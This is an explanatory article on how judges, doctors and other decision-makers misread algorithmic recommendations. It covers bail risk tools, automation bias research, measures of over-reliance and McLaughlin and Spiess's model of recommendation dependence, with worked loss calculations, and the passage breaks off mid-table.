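# How people misread AI recommendations

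## What an AI recommendation is and two ways to misread it

An AI recommendation is a message from an algorithm to a person who then makes a decision. It names an action, such as "release" or "order the test". Judges, doctors, caseworkers and managers receive such messages in their work. Researchers have described two errors people make with them. People can misunderstand what kind of message they have received, and they can fail to notice how strongly it influences them.

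Before a defendant's first appearance in New York City, the city's Criminal Justice Agency runs a tool that estimates how likely the person is to return to court. According to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), the judge then sees one of three messages: release on recognizance (on a promise to return, without bail), consider all options, or not recommended for release on recognizance. How the judge should interpret the message depends on what produced it, which may include a prediction, a rule that turns predictions into actions, and a designer's guess about how judges will respond.

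### What lies behind "do not release"

A prediction is an algorithm's estimate of how likely an outcome is. It does not include a recommended action. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool for American courts, predicts a defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of new criminal activity, each on a scale from 1 to 6. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that trains courts to use the tool, states in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* that the scores alone do not direct a judge to release or detain anyone.

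Local officials write the rule that turns a score into a recommended action. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, staff calculate the two scores, look them up in a grid to find a risk level from I to V, and read off the recommendation for that level. Levels I to IV lead to "Release", with more supervision at each higher level, and level V leads to "Detention Hearing". A flag for violent activity moves the defendant up one level. In San Francisco, the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney were among those who wrote the equivalent document, according to California Policy Lab's *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco*. Slides from Statistics Without Borders show that some charges there automatically produced "release not recommended". A San Francisco judge could therefore see that phrase both for a defendant with a high predicted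 risk and for one with a low predicted risk who faced one of those charges.

The designer's guess about the judge is harder to see, but it matters because the judge usually has private information, which is knowledge about the case that the algorithm lacks. (The term also covers information that the algorithm has and the person lacks.) A judge hears from the defence, the prosecution and sometimes the victim, and learns whether the defendant has a job or a home. A radiologist has the patient's clinical history, vital signs and laboratory results, which an image-reading algorithm lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextual information. A designer who knows that the person will use private information, and may also overreact, has reason to adjust the message to allow for both.

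Designers of bail tools think this way. Early versions of the Public Safety Assessment came with a framework that matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now tells courts to drop recommendations of detention, mainly on legal grounds. It also advises against using red or orange in the grid, because those colours "can needlessly raise concerns among decision makers". Changing the colours is meant only to alter how a judge reacts, since the prediction and the rule stay the same.

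### The two misreadings

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a designer who writes recommendations for a person with private information. Two terms used here come from that model. The optimal machine decision is the action the algorithm would choose if it decided alone. The optimal recommendation is the message that leads the person to the best final decision.

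The best cut-off for an algorithm that advises a judge generally differs from the best cut-off for one that decides alone. Suppose that wrongly releasing someone is four times as bad as wrongly detaining someone. An algorithm that decided alone would then detain everyone with a predicted risk above 20%. If it used the same cut-off for advice, and predicted risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would label four in five defendants "do not release", and the judge would learn very little from the label. A higher recommendation threshold, the level of predicted risk above which the algorithm recommends the safe action (here, detention), sorts the cases more usefully for a judge who will weigh them again.

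The other ingredient is reference dependence, the psychological tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by their absolute value. It is central to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. McLaughlin and Spiess apply it to advice. A person has recommendation dependence when the recommendation is their reference point, so that a mistake made against advice feels worse than the same mistake made while following it. Institutions can have a similar effect, for instance by auditing bad outcomes that follow an override. People are sophisticated about these facts if they are aware of them and naive if they are not. The same judge can be sophisticated about how the algorithm works and naive about their own recommendation dependence.

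Throughout their analysis McLaughlin and Spiess assume that people interpret recommendations correctly. Near the end they list ways in which this could fail, and the two misreadings come from that list:

- The person assumes that the recommendation is an optimal machine decision.
- The person is naive about their own recommendation dependence, and so assumes that the advice is optimal for someone who has none.

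In an invented example, the cut-off for an algorithm that decides alone is still 20%, and the best threshold for advising a judge without recommendation dependence is 50%. The designer expects judges to be reluctant to overrule "do not release", and has raised the threshold to 55% so that they see it less often. A judge who mistakes the recommendation for an optimal machine decision believes "do not release" applies to everyone above 20%. A judge who is naive about their own recommendation dependence believes it applies to everyone above 50%. Both judges underestimate the risk behind "do not release" and "release", the first judge by far more.

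Whether either belief is mistaken depends on how the advice was designed. If a court uses the algorithm's own preferred action as the advice, a judge who reads it that way is right. If the designer made no allowance for recommendation dependence, a judge who is unaware of their own dependence still draws the correct inference about the defendant, though they may follow the advice too often for other reasons. According to the Public Safety Assessment's guide, judges should treat the entries in its grid only as a starting point, not as "recommendations", because judges often know more about the person or the case.

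McLaughlin and Spiess add a third case, in which a person can understand only a simple representation or explanation of the recommendation. For example, a judge might know the New Orleans grid only as "level V is bad." McLaughlin and Spiess present all three cases as extensions, and they define each misreading but give no results about it.

The misreading about recommendation dependence is related to unrecognised reliance, a looser, everyday phenomenon in which advice influences people more than they believe or report. A doctor can show unrecognised reliance without having any theory about the designer's threshold, so evidence that people underreport the influence of advice is relevant to the formal misreading but does not establish it.

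### Automation bias

By then, psychologists had been studying the errors people make with automated advice for decades. The term automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when flight computers were taking over navigation and fault detection. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a four-year programme that a group at the University of Illinois at Chicago ran with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". More simply, automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence.

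Relying too much on an AI system can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a fracture that the software did not mark.

Skitka measured both in a flight simulation with 80 undergraduates. Each student tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events over eight sessions. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students without it. For another six events, it gave a wrong instruction, and students followed 3.92 of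 these instructions on average. One student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

In the same experiment, though, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it, because the aid helped on the many events where it was right. They also underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. So people can underrate a system overall and still follow it when a gauge in front of them contradicts it.

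A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), linked automation bias to complacency, which arises when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. It found complacency among experts as well as beginners. Researchers have since also documented automation bias in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

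### When following wrong advice is an error

Over-reliance means following advice more than its accuracy and one's own information justify. Automation neglect means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy justifies. Agarwal and colleagues say a person shows automation bias when they overweight the AI's information relative to their own, and automation neglect when they underweight it. This statistical definition of "automation bias" is narrower than the one from aviation.

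Many studies use a simpler test, which is easy to apply but can give the wrong answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts accepting incorrect advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that much the same definition is common across several fields, which also count delegating to a system when one should not as over-reliance.

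If an adviser is right in 90% of cases, a person alone is right in 70%, and nothing shows in which cases either is right, the person does best by following the advice every time. Out of 100 decisions, 90 will then be correct and 10 will be mistakes. By the simple test, all 10 mistakes are over-reliance, because the person followed wrong advice each time. Yet overriding the adviser in 20 of those cases, picked at random, would result in four fewer correct decisions on average.

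Asking for the person's own answer first does not remove the problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a finer scheme, taken from Schemmer and colleagues, that counts over-reliance only when the person was initially right and switched to wrong advice. If the decision has two options and the adviser's and person's errors are independent, the two will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, with the adviser right in 27 and the person right in 7. Someone who always follows the adviser will correct 27 errors and make 7 new ones, and the finer scheme will still count those 7 as over-reliance.

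Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, attribute the problem to judging reliance on AI by its outcome. Suppose an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. They propose judging the strategy instead, under which reliance is appropriate when the person could expect the AI to do better than they would themselves.

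What the person could expect depends on what they know about the case. In Fok and Weld's example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but goes wrong in snow, so an experienced photographer overrides it there. Suppose the person can see a warning sign in 10 of the 100 cases above, and in those ten the adviser is right five times and the person nine times. The adviser's overall accuracy is still 90% and the person's is still 70%. But a person who overrides the adviser only in those ten cases gets 94 right, while one who always follows it gets 90 and now does over-rely. Skitka's students were in an extreme version of this position because they had gauges they knew to be accurate, so their commission errors were real errors.

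Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this into a formal test. They look only at cases where the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own answer, and define the reliance level as the probability that the person goes with the AI in those cases:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own answer)

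They then calculate the same quantity for a rational decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the two answers. A person over-relies if their level is above the rational one and under-relies if it is below. In the example without warning signs, the rational level is 100%, so over-reliance is impossible and every override counts as under-reliance.

The framework also separates how often people follow advice from whether they follow it in the right cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, which trusting the AI less overall would not have fixed.

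To show over-reliance, a study has to measure the person's accuracy without advice and the adviser's accuracy on the same cases, and record the information the person had about each case. Guo and colleagues sketch such a study, in which 200 people each judge 20 defendants alone and then again with an AI recommendation. The researchers record each defendant's profile, both answers, the recommendation and the actual outcome.

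Real courts provide much less evidence. The recommendation is often in the file before the judge forms a view, so there is no unaided decision to compare with the final one, and the dataset will not include what the judge noticed in the courtroom. Nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. Research such as Albright's study of bail in Kentucky can show that a recommendation changed judges' decisions, but showing that judges followed it too much also requires this missing information.

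## Theory: why a recommendation can change a decision beyond the information in it

A recommendation can affect a decision by giving the person information about the case and by changing how much they mind making a particular mistake. In the standard economic theory of persuasion, a message works only through the information in it. McLaughlin and Spiess's 2022 model includes both effects, so it can be used to calculate how a judge would respond to the same information with and without the second effect, which is called recommendation dependence.

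### The model

The model has a designer, such as a court system, and a person who decides, such as a judge. The person chooses between a risky action (release) and a safe action (detention). The outcome is good if the defendant would return to court when released, and bad if not. The person has a private signal, H (for human), and the algorithm has its own signal, M (for machine). H might summarise what the judge learned at the hearing, and M the defendant's record of missed court dates. Events then happen in this order:

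1. The designer chooses a rule that turns M into one of two messages, "risky" or "safe". The person knows the rule.
2. The algorithm applies the rule to a case and sends the message.
3. The person combines the message with H and acts.
4. The outcome determines whether the action was a mistake.

Only mistakes cause a loss. The loss is c_I when the person takes the safe action but the outcome would have been good, and c_II when they take the risky action and the outcome is bad. The designer wants to minimize the average loss, called the expected loss. The person cares about the same losses, but also feels an extra loss, Δ_I or Δ_II, after a mistake made by going against the recommendation.

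| Mistake | Message | Cost to the designer | Cost as the person feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detaining someone who would have returned | "safe" | c_I | c_I |
| Detaining someone who would have returned | "risky" | c_I | c_I + Δ_I |
| Releasing someone who does not return | "risky" | c_II | c_II |
| Releasing someone who does not return | "safe" | c_II | c_II + Δ_II |

These costs determine how much risk the person will accept. Let p be the probability of a bad outcome given everything the person knows, including the message. For a person without recommendation dependence, releasing has an expected cost of p × c_II and detaining has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. Releasing is at least as good when the first amount is no larger than the second, which means when

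p ≤ p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

A person with recommendation dependence makes the same comparison with the extra losses added. After "safe", a mistaken release costs c_II + Δ_II, so the person releases only when

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

After "risky", a mistaken detention costs c_I + Δ_I, so the person releases when

p ≤ (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

The person therefore accepts less risk than p* after a "safe" recommendation and more risk than p* after a "risky" one. Suppose wrongly releasing someone is three times as bad as wrongly detaining someone (c_I = 1 and c_II = 3), and Δ_II is 4. A judge without recommendation dependence releases anyone whose risk is 25% or less. After a "safe" recommendation, a judge with recommendation dependence releases only those whose risk is 12.5% or less. If both judges read the "safe" message correctly and put a defendant's risk at 20%, the first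 releases the defendant and the second detains them.

### Blame and loss aversion

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why people might feel these extra losses. One is institutional. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, which is harder to do after overriding an algorithm. A hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if every assessment of the candidate was positive.

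Blame of this kind mostly falls on risky actions. Nobody observes the mistake when a judge detains someone who would have returned to court, or when a manager turns down an applicant who would have done well. An unnecessary medical test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. This is a reason to expect Δ_II to be larger than Δ_I, and McLaughlin and Spiess set Δ_I to zero in their main example. Albright finds that recommendations change how much risk judges accept in Kentucky bail decisions, which is consistent with the general account.

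The other reason is loss aversion, the part of prospect theory in which losses from a reference point weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Let λ be the factor by which they weigh more, and let the reference point be the result of following the recommendation. Suppose the message is "safe" and the judge releases the defendant anyway. If the defendant does not return, the judge is worse off by c_II than if they had followed the advice, and feels this as λ × c_II. If the defendant does return, the judge is better off by c_I, which counts at its ordinary value. The judge behaves exactly as if a mistaken release against advice carried an extra loss of (λ − 1) × c_II. The same reasoning after "risky" gives an extra loss of (λ − 1) × c_I for a mistaken detention. In both cases,

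Δ = (λ − 1)c

where c is the ordinary cost of the mistake.

The two explanations lead to different predictions because blame may apply only to mistaken releases, while loss aversion applies to both kinds of mistake. With λ = 7/3 and the costs above, Δ_II is again 4, but Δ_I is about 1.33. The judge still accepts at most 12.5% risk after "safe", but now accepts up to 43.75% after "risky", well above the 25% the designer wants.

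A third possibility is that overriding carries a fixed penalty, d, whatever happens afterwards, such as a form the judge must fill in each time. After advice to detain, the judge then releases when p is at most (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II). Setting d = 0.5 has the same effect on this threshold as Δ_II = 4, but the two differ when the judge is certain the advice is wrong. A judge who fears only mistakes will always override it, whereas if d is larger than c_I, the judge will detain even a defendant they are sure would return, because filling in the form is worse for them than detaining someone by mistake.

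### A worked example

In McLaughlin and Spiess's main example, H and M are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad when H + M is at least 1. Someone who saw both numbers would never make a mistake, but the judge sees only H and the algorithm only M. The loss figures below are calculated from this example with c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, and do not appear in the paper.

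Without advice, the probability of a bad outcome is H, so the judge releases when H is 0.25 or less. Mistaken releases contribute 0.094 to the expected loss and mistaken detentions contribute 0.281, for a total of 0.375. An algorithm that decided alone would apply the same rule to M and have the same expected loss.

Now suppose the algorithm sends "risky" when M is at most 0.5 and "safe" otherwise. After "risky", a judge whose own signal, H, is below 0.5 knows that the outcome will be good, because M and H cannot add up to 1. The judge is in doubt only when H is between 0.5 and 1, where the probability of a bad outcome rises steadily from 0 to 1, as it did in the original problem. The judge releases in the lowest quarter of that range, up to H = 0.625. After "safe", the judge is in doubt when H is between 0 and 0.5, and releases up to H = 0.125. After either message, the judge is in doubt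 half the time, and the average loss in those cases is still 0.375. The overall loss is therefore half as large, at 0.1875.

For any recommendation threshold m, the same argument gives

expected loss = 0.375 × [m² + (1 − m)²]

This is lowest at m = 0.5. The table also includes a version with a third message, "don't know", and versions in which the judge has recommendation dependence with Δ_II = 4 and Δ_I = 0.

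| Advice | Δ_II | Thresholds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.3750 |
| Two messages, using the optimal machine decision | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2344 |
| Two messages, best design | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1875 |
| Three messages, best design | 0 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.1250 |
| Two messages, ignoring recommendation dependence | 4 | 0.50 | 0.1953 |
| Two messages, best design | 4 | 0.52 | 0.1950 |
| Three messages, best design | 4 | 0.34 and 0.68 | 0.1283 |

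### Why the best decision is not the best advice

If the designer in this example uses the optimal machine decision as the advice, three in four defendants are labelled "safe" and the expected loss is 0.2344, a quarter higher than with the best threshold. This happens even though the judge understands the label perfectly and has no recommendation dependence. As with the 20% cut-off described earlier, the label covers too many people for the judge to learn much from it.

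The best threshold splits the cases evenly in this example, but not always. If both mistakes in the example were equally bad, the algorithm's threshold would also be 0.5, and there would be no gap between the two thresholds.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they report results. Andrews and Shapiro (2021), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, distinguish two measures of how good a report is. Decision risk is the expected loss if readers must do what the report recommends. Communication risk is the expected loss if readers learn what they can from the report and then do what they think best. The two measures lead to the same choice of report if all readers have the same beliefs and goals, because the analyst can then report the best decision, but they can conflict when readers differ. Andrews and Shapiro note that the mathematics also covers a single reader who, like a judge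 with private information, knows something the analyst doesn't.

In one of Andrews and Shapiro's examples, an analyst reports on a trial in which several treatments did equally well. If doctors had to follow the report, the analyst should pick one of the treatments at random, because naming none would leave patients untreated. If doctors are free to choose, "inconclusive" is a better report, because a doctor who has another reason to prefer one of the treatments can see that the trial gives no reason to change. Every reporting rule that is defensible in one of these situations is worse than some alternative in the other. Andrews and Shapiro note that UpToDate, a publisher of clinical recommendations, did not pick a winner among a group of antidepressants and told doctors to choose on other grounds, such as the patient's preference.

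The conflict between deciding well and communicating well can disappear when the designer is very cautious. Suppose the designer wants to minimize the loss of whichever reader does worst, and the set of beliefs readers might hold includes every mixture of any two beliefs in it. Andrews and Shapiro prove that, under some technical conditions, a rule that is best for making decisions by this standard is also best for communicating.

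A gap can also arise when the person has no private information. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies a series of linked decisions in which a person sometimes follows the algorithm and otherwise goes back to old habits. The adherence level is the share of the time that the person follows the algorithm.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example can be read as a doctor choosing whether to start a new treatment. The treatment is slightly better than the old one if the doctor continues it correctly, but the doctor's usual next step would be harmful after it. This habit hasn't mattered so far because the doctor has never used the new treatment. With the settings in their illustration, the old practice is worth 0.50, and the algorithm's plan is worth 0.55 if the doctor always follows it. By their formula, a doctor who follows the plan 90% of the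 time gets only 0.455, which is worse than the old practice. The plan is better than the old practice only if the doctor follows it more than 95% of the time.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that at any adherence level between 0 and 100%, recommending the best plan can do worse than the old practice by any amount, depending on the problem. This is a worst-case result, and they also give an example in which partial adherence does better than either the algorithm's plan or the old practice. But low adherence is common enough to matter. They cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. They also cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where researchers changed the recommended box size for orders in which workers were likely to overrule it. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

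In an online experiment reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with recommendations from one of several algorithms, assigned at random. People did better with recommendations designed to add to what they knew than with those designed to be the best hiring decisions. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice only when they were unsure. People who used it did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm on its own. The experiment supports the claim that designers should not just use the machine's best decision as advice. But participants had less at stake than a judge or a doctor would, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be in a court or a hospital.

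### What recommendation dependence does to decisions

In the uniform example with a threshold of 0.5, a judge without recommendation dependence follows "safe" 87.5% of the time. With Δ_II = 4, this rises to 93.75%. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that for any fixed rule, larger extra losses never reduce how often people follow the advice. If the extra losses are extremely large, people override the advice only when they are practically certain.

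The extra adherence makes decisions worse from the designer's point of view, because some of the judge's private information goes unused. The harm depends on how hard the case is. A judge who is certain about a defendant cannot make a mistake and so has no extra loss to fear, but one who would be uncertain whatever they decided may just follow the recommendation.

In the example, the expected loss rises modestly, from 0.1875 to 0.1953, or about 4%, even though a mistaken release against advice feels more than twice as bad to the judge as an ordinary one. The first decisions to change are those where the two actions have nearly the same expected loss, so switching between them adds little. The increase grows with the square of the distance between the judge's threshold and the designer's, so it stays small unless the two are far apart.

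Large extra losses can make advice worse than no advice. A person without recommendation dependence who understands the advice can always disregard it, so on average it cannot hurt them. Recommendation dependence makes advice harder to disregard. For example, a judge deciding alone might be wrong in 10% of cases, but never completely certain, while an algorithm is wrong in 30%, with both kinds of mistake equally bad. If the extra losses are large enough, the judge will always follow the algorithm and will be wrong at least 30% of the time. Changing the recommendation threshold cannot fix this, because 30% is the algorithm's lowest error rate at any threshold.

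The uniform example shows a milder version. If both extra losses are very large and the threshold is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5, compared with 0.375 without advice. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 returns the loss to 0.375, but then the judge only carries out the algorithm's decisions.

When the extra losses are smaller, the designer can send the distorting message less often. With Δ_II = 4 and Δ_I = 0, the best threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.52, so slightly fewer defendants are labelled "safe". "Safe" now implies a somewhat higher risk than before, and "risky" is somewhat less reassuring because it covers more cases. The judge therefore requires a lower H to release anyone. The cut-off falls from 0.0625 to 0.06 after "safe" and from 0.625 to 0.61 after "risky".

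In this example, the adjustment lowers the expected loss only from 0.1953 to 0.1950, which recovers 4% of the harm from recommendation dependence. A designer who got the adjustment slightly wrong, or made none, would do almost as well.

The direction of the adjustment also depends on where the extra losses come from. McLaughlin and Spiess state that, when recommendation dependence is weak and some technical conditions hold, the best threshold rises with Δ_II and falls with Δ_I. They also suggest that loss aversion is a reason to concentrate on Δ_II, because it is the larger of the two when mistaken releases cost more. But the larger extra loss does not necessarily do more harm. In their example with λ = 7/3, Δ_II is three times Δ_I, yet the judge's threshold moves further from 25% after "risky" than after "safe". The best recommendation threshold is then 0.48, slightly lower than it would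 be without dependence. A designer who knows that judges are reluctant to override recommendations, but not whether they fear blame or are loss-averse, would not know which way to move the threshold.

### Withholding advice

A designer can also withhold a recommendation in borderline cases. In the example, the best three-message design sends "risky" for the lowest third of values of M, "safe" for the highest third, and "don't know" in between. This reduces the expected loss from 0.1875 to 0.125 for a judge without recommendation dependence, and from 0.1950 to 0.1283 for a judge with Δ_II = 4. The second reduction is larger by about 0.004, which is the benefit of relieving the judge of pressure to follow advice. The rest of the benefit comes from the extra information in a third message.

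McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a designer with three messages, one of which is "don't know", can always do at least as well as the better of the person alone and the algorithm alone, as long as "don't know" creates no extra loss of its own. The guarantee needs few other assumptions, but it is fairly weak, because the designer can meet it by choosing between two simple policies. One is to always send "don't know", so that the person decides as they would have without advice. The other is to always recommend the optimal machine decision. A person with recommendation dependence overrides that recommendation only on strong evidence, so overrides improve the result on average. Whether the designer can do better than both the person and the algorithm depends on the details of the case.

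The assumption that "don't know" creates no extra loss may not hold in practice. A judge who sees "consider all options", the middle message in New York City's release assessment, knows that the tool could have recommended release and did not. Despite the neutral wording, the judge may see the message as a mild warning and fear being blamed for ignoring it.

Hiding a risk score that the judge normally sees gives the judge less information, whereas withholding a recommendation in a two-message system adds a third message and so gives the judge more. Andrews and Shapiro prove that making a report less detailed can never help readers who respond only to information. McLaughlin and Spiess show that it can help readers who treat the score as an implied recommendation.

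In the second example, both mistakes carry a loss of 1, and the probability of a bad outcome is the average of H and M. The algorithm's score then ranges from 25% to 75%, and the judge treats any score above 50% as a recommendation to detain. Suppose Δ_II is 2. A difference of two percentage points in the score can then change the decision, because a judge who sees 51% will always detain, however favourable their own information is, while a judge who sees 49% will weigh the score and their own information properly.

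If the designer hides scores between about 40% and 60%, the judge knows only that the case is close and relies on H. The expected loss, calculated from this example, falls from 0.354 to 0.340. With full scores and no recommendation dependence it would be 0.333, so hiding the scores removes about two thirds of the harm from recommendation dependence. For a judge without recommendation dependence, hiding the same scores would raise the loss from 0.333 to 0.336. With these numbers, hiding scores therefore reduces the loss more if the designer is right about the judge than it increases the loss if the designer is wrong.

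McLaughlin and Spiess also conclude that, in their model, the designer should leave out a recommendation that follows from a score the judge already sees. Such a recommendation adds no information and can only distort the decision.

### How much depends on the assumptions

These results assume that the person and the designer agree about the ordinary costs of mistakes. If they disagree, recommendation dependence can be useful. Suppose the designer thinks a mistaken release is three times as bad as a mistaken detention, and so would accept a risk of up to 25%. The judge thinks the two mistakes are equally bad and accepts up to 50%. With two messages and a threshold of 0.5, the expected loss by the designer's standard is 0.25. If the judge also has Δ_II = 2, they accept a risk of up to 1 / (1 + 1 + 2), or 25%, after "safe", as the designer wants, and the loss falls to 0.219. The correction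 is only partial because the judge's threshold after "risky" is still too high.

The same reluctance to override does harm if the judge is already more cautious than the designer, because it makes the judge detain even more people. Whether recommendation dependence is good or bad therefore depends on how the person's weighing of errors differs from the designer's, and on whose is right. The model uses the designer's as the standard. If a court found that judges detained more people after "safe", that finding alone would not show whether the advice was distorting good decisions or correcting lenient ones.

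Another assumption is that the extra losses affect the judge's choices but do not count as real harm. This is reasonable if they come from a passing feeling of regret, but less so if a doctor who overrides an algorithm faces a lawsuit, which is costly for the doctor and the hospital. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if the designer counts these losses in full, the designer and the person have the same goals again, but the designer now also has to try to avoid the losses. In the uniform example with Δ_II = 4, the best threshold then rises from 0.52 to 0.54, because each "safe" message exposes the judge to possible blame.

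The model also assumes that the judge and the designer both know how H, M and the outcome are related. To interpret a message, the judge must know the designer's rule as well, and a judge who is wrong about the rule will misjudge the risk behind each message. To choose the rule, the designer must know the size of the judge's extra losses. The threshold results further assume that H and M are unrelated after accounting for the facts both sides know, and that a higher value of either always means more risk. The first of these two assumptions would fail if, for example, a judge's impression of a defendant came partly from a past arrest that was also in the algorithm's data, and the judge did not know it was there.

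Designers rarely have this knowledge, since they cannot see what the judge knows. In their later paper, McLaughlin and Spiess avoid the problem by considering what the person would do in each case after each possible recommendation and after none, without modelling the person's reasoning. Their main assumption is that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended action. They can then split the average result into what would happen if everyone followed the advice and the gain or loss from the cases where people do not.

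This approach gives designers with limited data two practical methods. If the designer has records only of decisions made without advice, and people are more likely to follow advice where they decide badly, the algorithm should learn from people's mistakes and not just from outcomes. A designer who can run an experiment can send recommendations at random and measure the results. Neither method needs an estimate of Δ_I or Δ_II. But a measured response combines the effects of information and recommendation dependence, so a designer could learn that judges follow "do not release" without learning why.

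## Theory: what each misreading costs

The main example in McLaughlin and Spiess gives enough detail to calculate the loss from each misreading. The losses below are calculated from that example and do not appear in their paper.

As before, c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, so a judge without recommendation dependence accepts a risk of up to p* = 25%. The outcome is bad when the judge's signal H and the algorithm's signal M add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends "risky" (release) when M is at most m, and "safe" (detain) otherwise.

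Suppose the judge believes that the threshold is n, when it is really m. After "risky", the judge thinks that M lies somewhere between 0 and n. For values of H above 1 − n, the judge then puts the probability of a bad outcome at (H + n − 1) / n. This reaches 25% at

h_r = 1 − n(1 − p*)

and the judge releases everyone with an H up to that level. After "safe", the judge thinks that M lies between n and 1, puts the probability at H / (1 − n), and releases up to

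h_s = (1 − n) × c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

Both cut-offs depend on the threshold the judge believes in. What happens to the defendants also depends on the real one:

expected loss = c_II × [(m − 1 + h_r)² + h_s²] / 2 + c_I × [(1 − h_r)² + (1 − m − h_s)²] / 2

The first two squares are for mistaken releases, after "risky" and "safe" respectively, and the second two are for mistaken detentions. Half of each square is the probability of that mistake.

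### Mistaking the advice for the algorithm's own decision

A judge who assumes the recommendation is an optimal machine decision believes the threshold is 0.25. If the designer has chosen the best threshold for advice, the actual threshold is 0.5.

| | Judge who knows the threshold is 0.5 | Judge who believes it is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases after "risky" if H is at most | 0.625 | 0.8125 |
| Releases after "safe" if H is at most | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
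| Highest real risk accepted after "risky" | 25% | 62.5% |
| Highest real risk accepted after "safe" | 25% | 37.5% |
| Mistaken releases, share of all cases | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Mistaken detentions, share of all cases | 14.1% | 6.6% |
| Expected loss | 0.1875 | 0.2656 |

The mistaken judge thinks they never accept a risk above 25%, but after a "risky" recommendation they accept risks of up to 62.5%. They make fewer mistakes in total, 13.3% of cases compared with 15.6%, but mistaken releases, the more harmful kind, become about four times as common.

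About 90% of the extra loss comes after the message "risky". The judge takes it to mean that M is below 0.25, which would be very reassuring, but M could be anything up to 0.5. The judge is also too lenient after "safe", but by much less.

This one false belief makes the judge follow "risky" recommendations too often and "safe" ones too rarely. The judge follows both 81% of the time, when the right rates would be 62.5% for "risky" and 87.5% for "safe". A researcher who looked only at "risky" recommendations would see over-reliance, and one who looked only at "safe" recommendations would see under-reliance. Neither pattern would show that the judge trusts the algorithm too much or too little in general.

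Whether the judge detains too many people or too few depends on which mistake is worse. If mistaken detentions were three times as bad as mistaken releases, an algorithm that decided alone would use a threshold of 0.75. A judge who mistook the algorithm's advice for its decision would then detain too many people, with the same expected loss of 0.2656. If both mistakes were equally bad, the two thresholds would be the same and the misreading would not increase the expected loss.

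The best threshold, 0.5, improves on sending the optimal machine decision only if judges know about the threshold. If the designer doesn't explain it, the loss is 0.2656, which is higher than the 0.2344 from sending the optimal machine decision to a judge who understands it.

A designer who foresees the misreading but cannot correct it can choose the threshold that works best with the judge's cut-offs, which stay at 0.8125 and 0.1875 whatever the designer does. That threshold is 0.344, and it gives a loss of 0.2168. Sending the optimal machine decision would give a higher loss, even though the judge would read that advice correctly. Explaining the rule would reduce the loss further, to 0.1875.

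Misread advice can also be worse than no advice. The judge's loss without advice is 0.375. With advice, the loss is higher than 0.375 if the judge believes the threshold is 0.25 when it is really above 0.625. This can happen even to a judge with no recommendation dependence, who could not do worse on average with advice they understood.

### Being unaware of one's own recommendation dependence

In the other misreading, the designer raises the threshold to allow for the judge's reluctance to override "safe". The judge is unaware of this reluctance and believes the threshold is still 0.5.

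The table compares this judge with one who has the same reluctance but is aware of it, and so works out the real threshold. In each row, the designer has chosen the best threshold for that judge. An unlimited Δ_II means the judge never releases anyone after "safe" unless the judge is certain.

| Δ_II | Is the judge aware of their own recommendation dependence? | Best threshold | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
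| 4 | Yes | 0.520 | 0.1950 |
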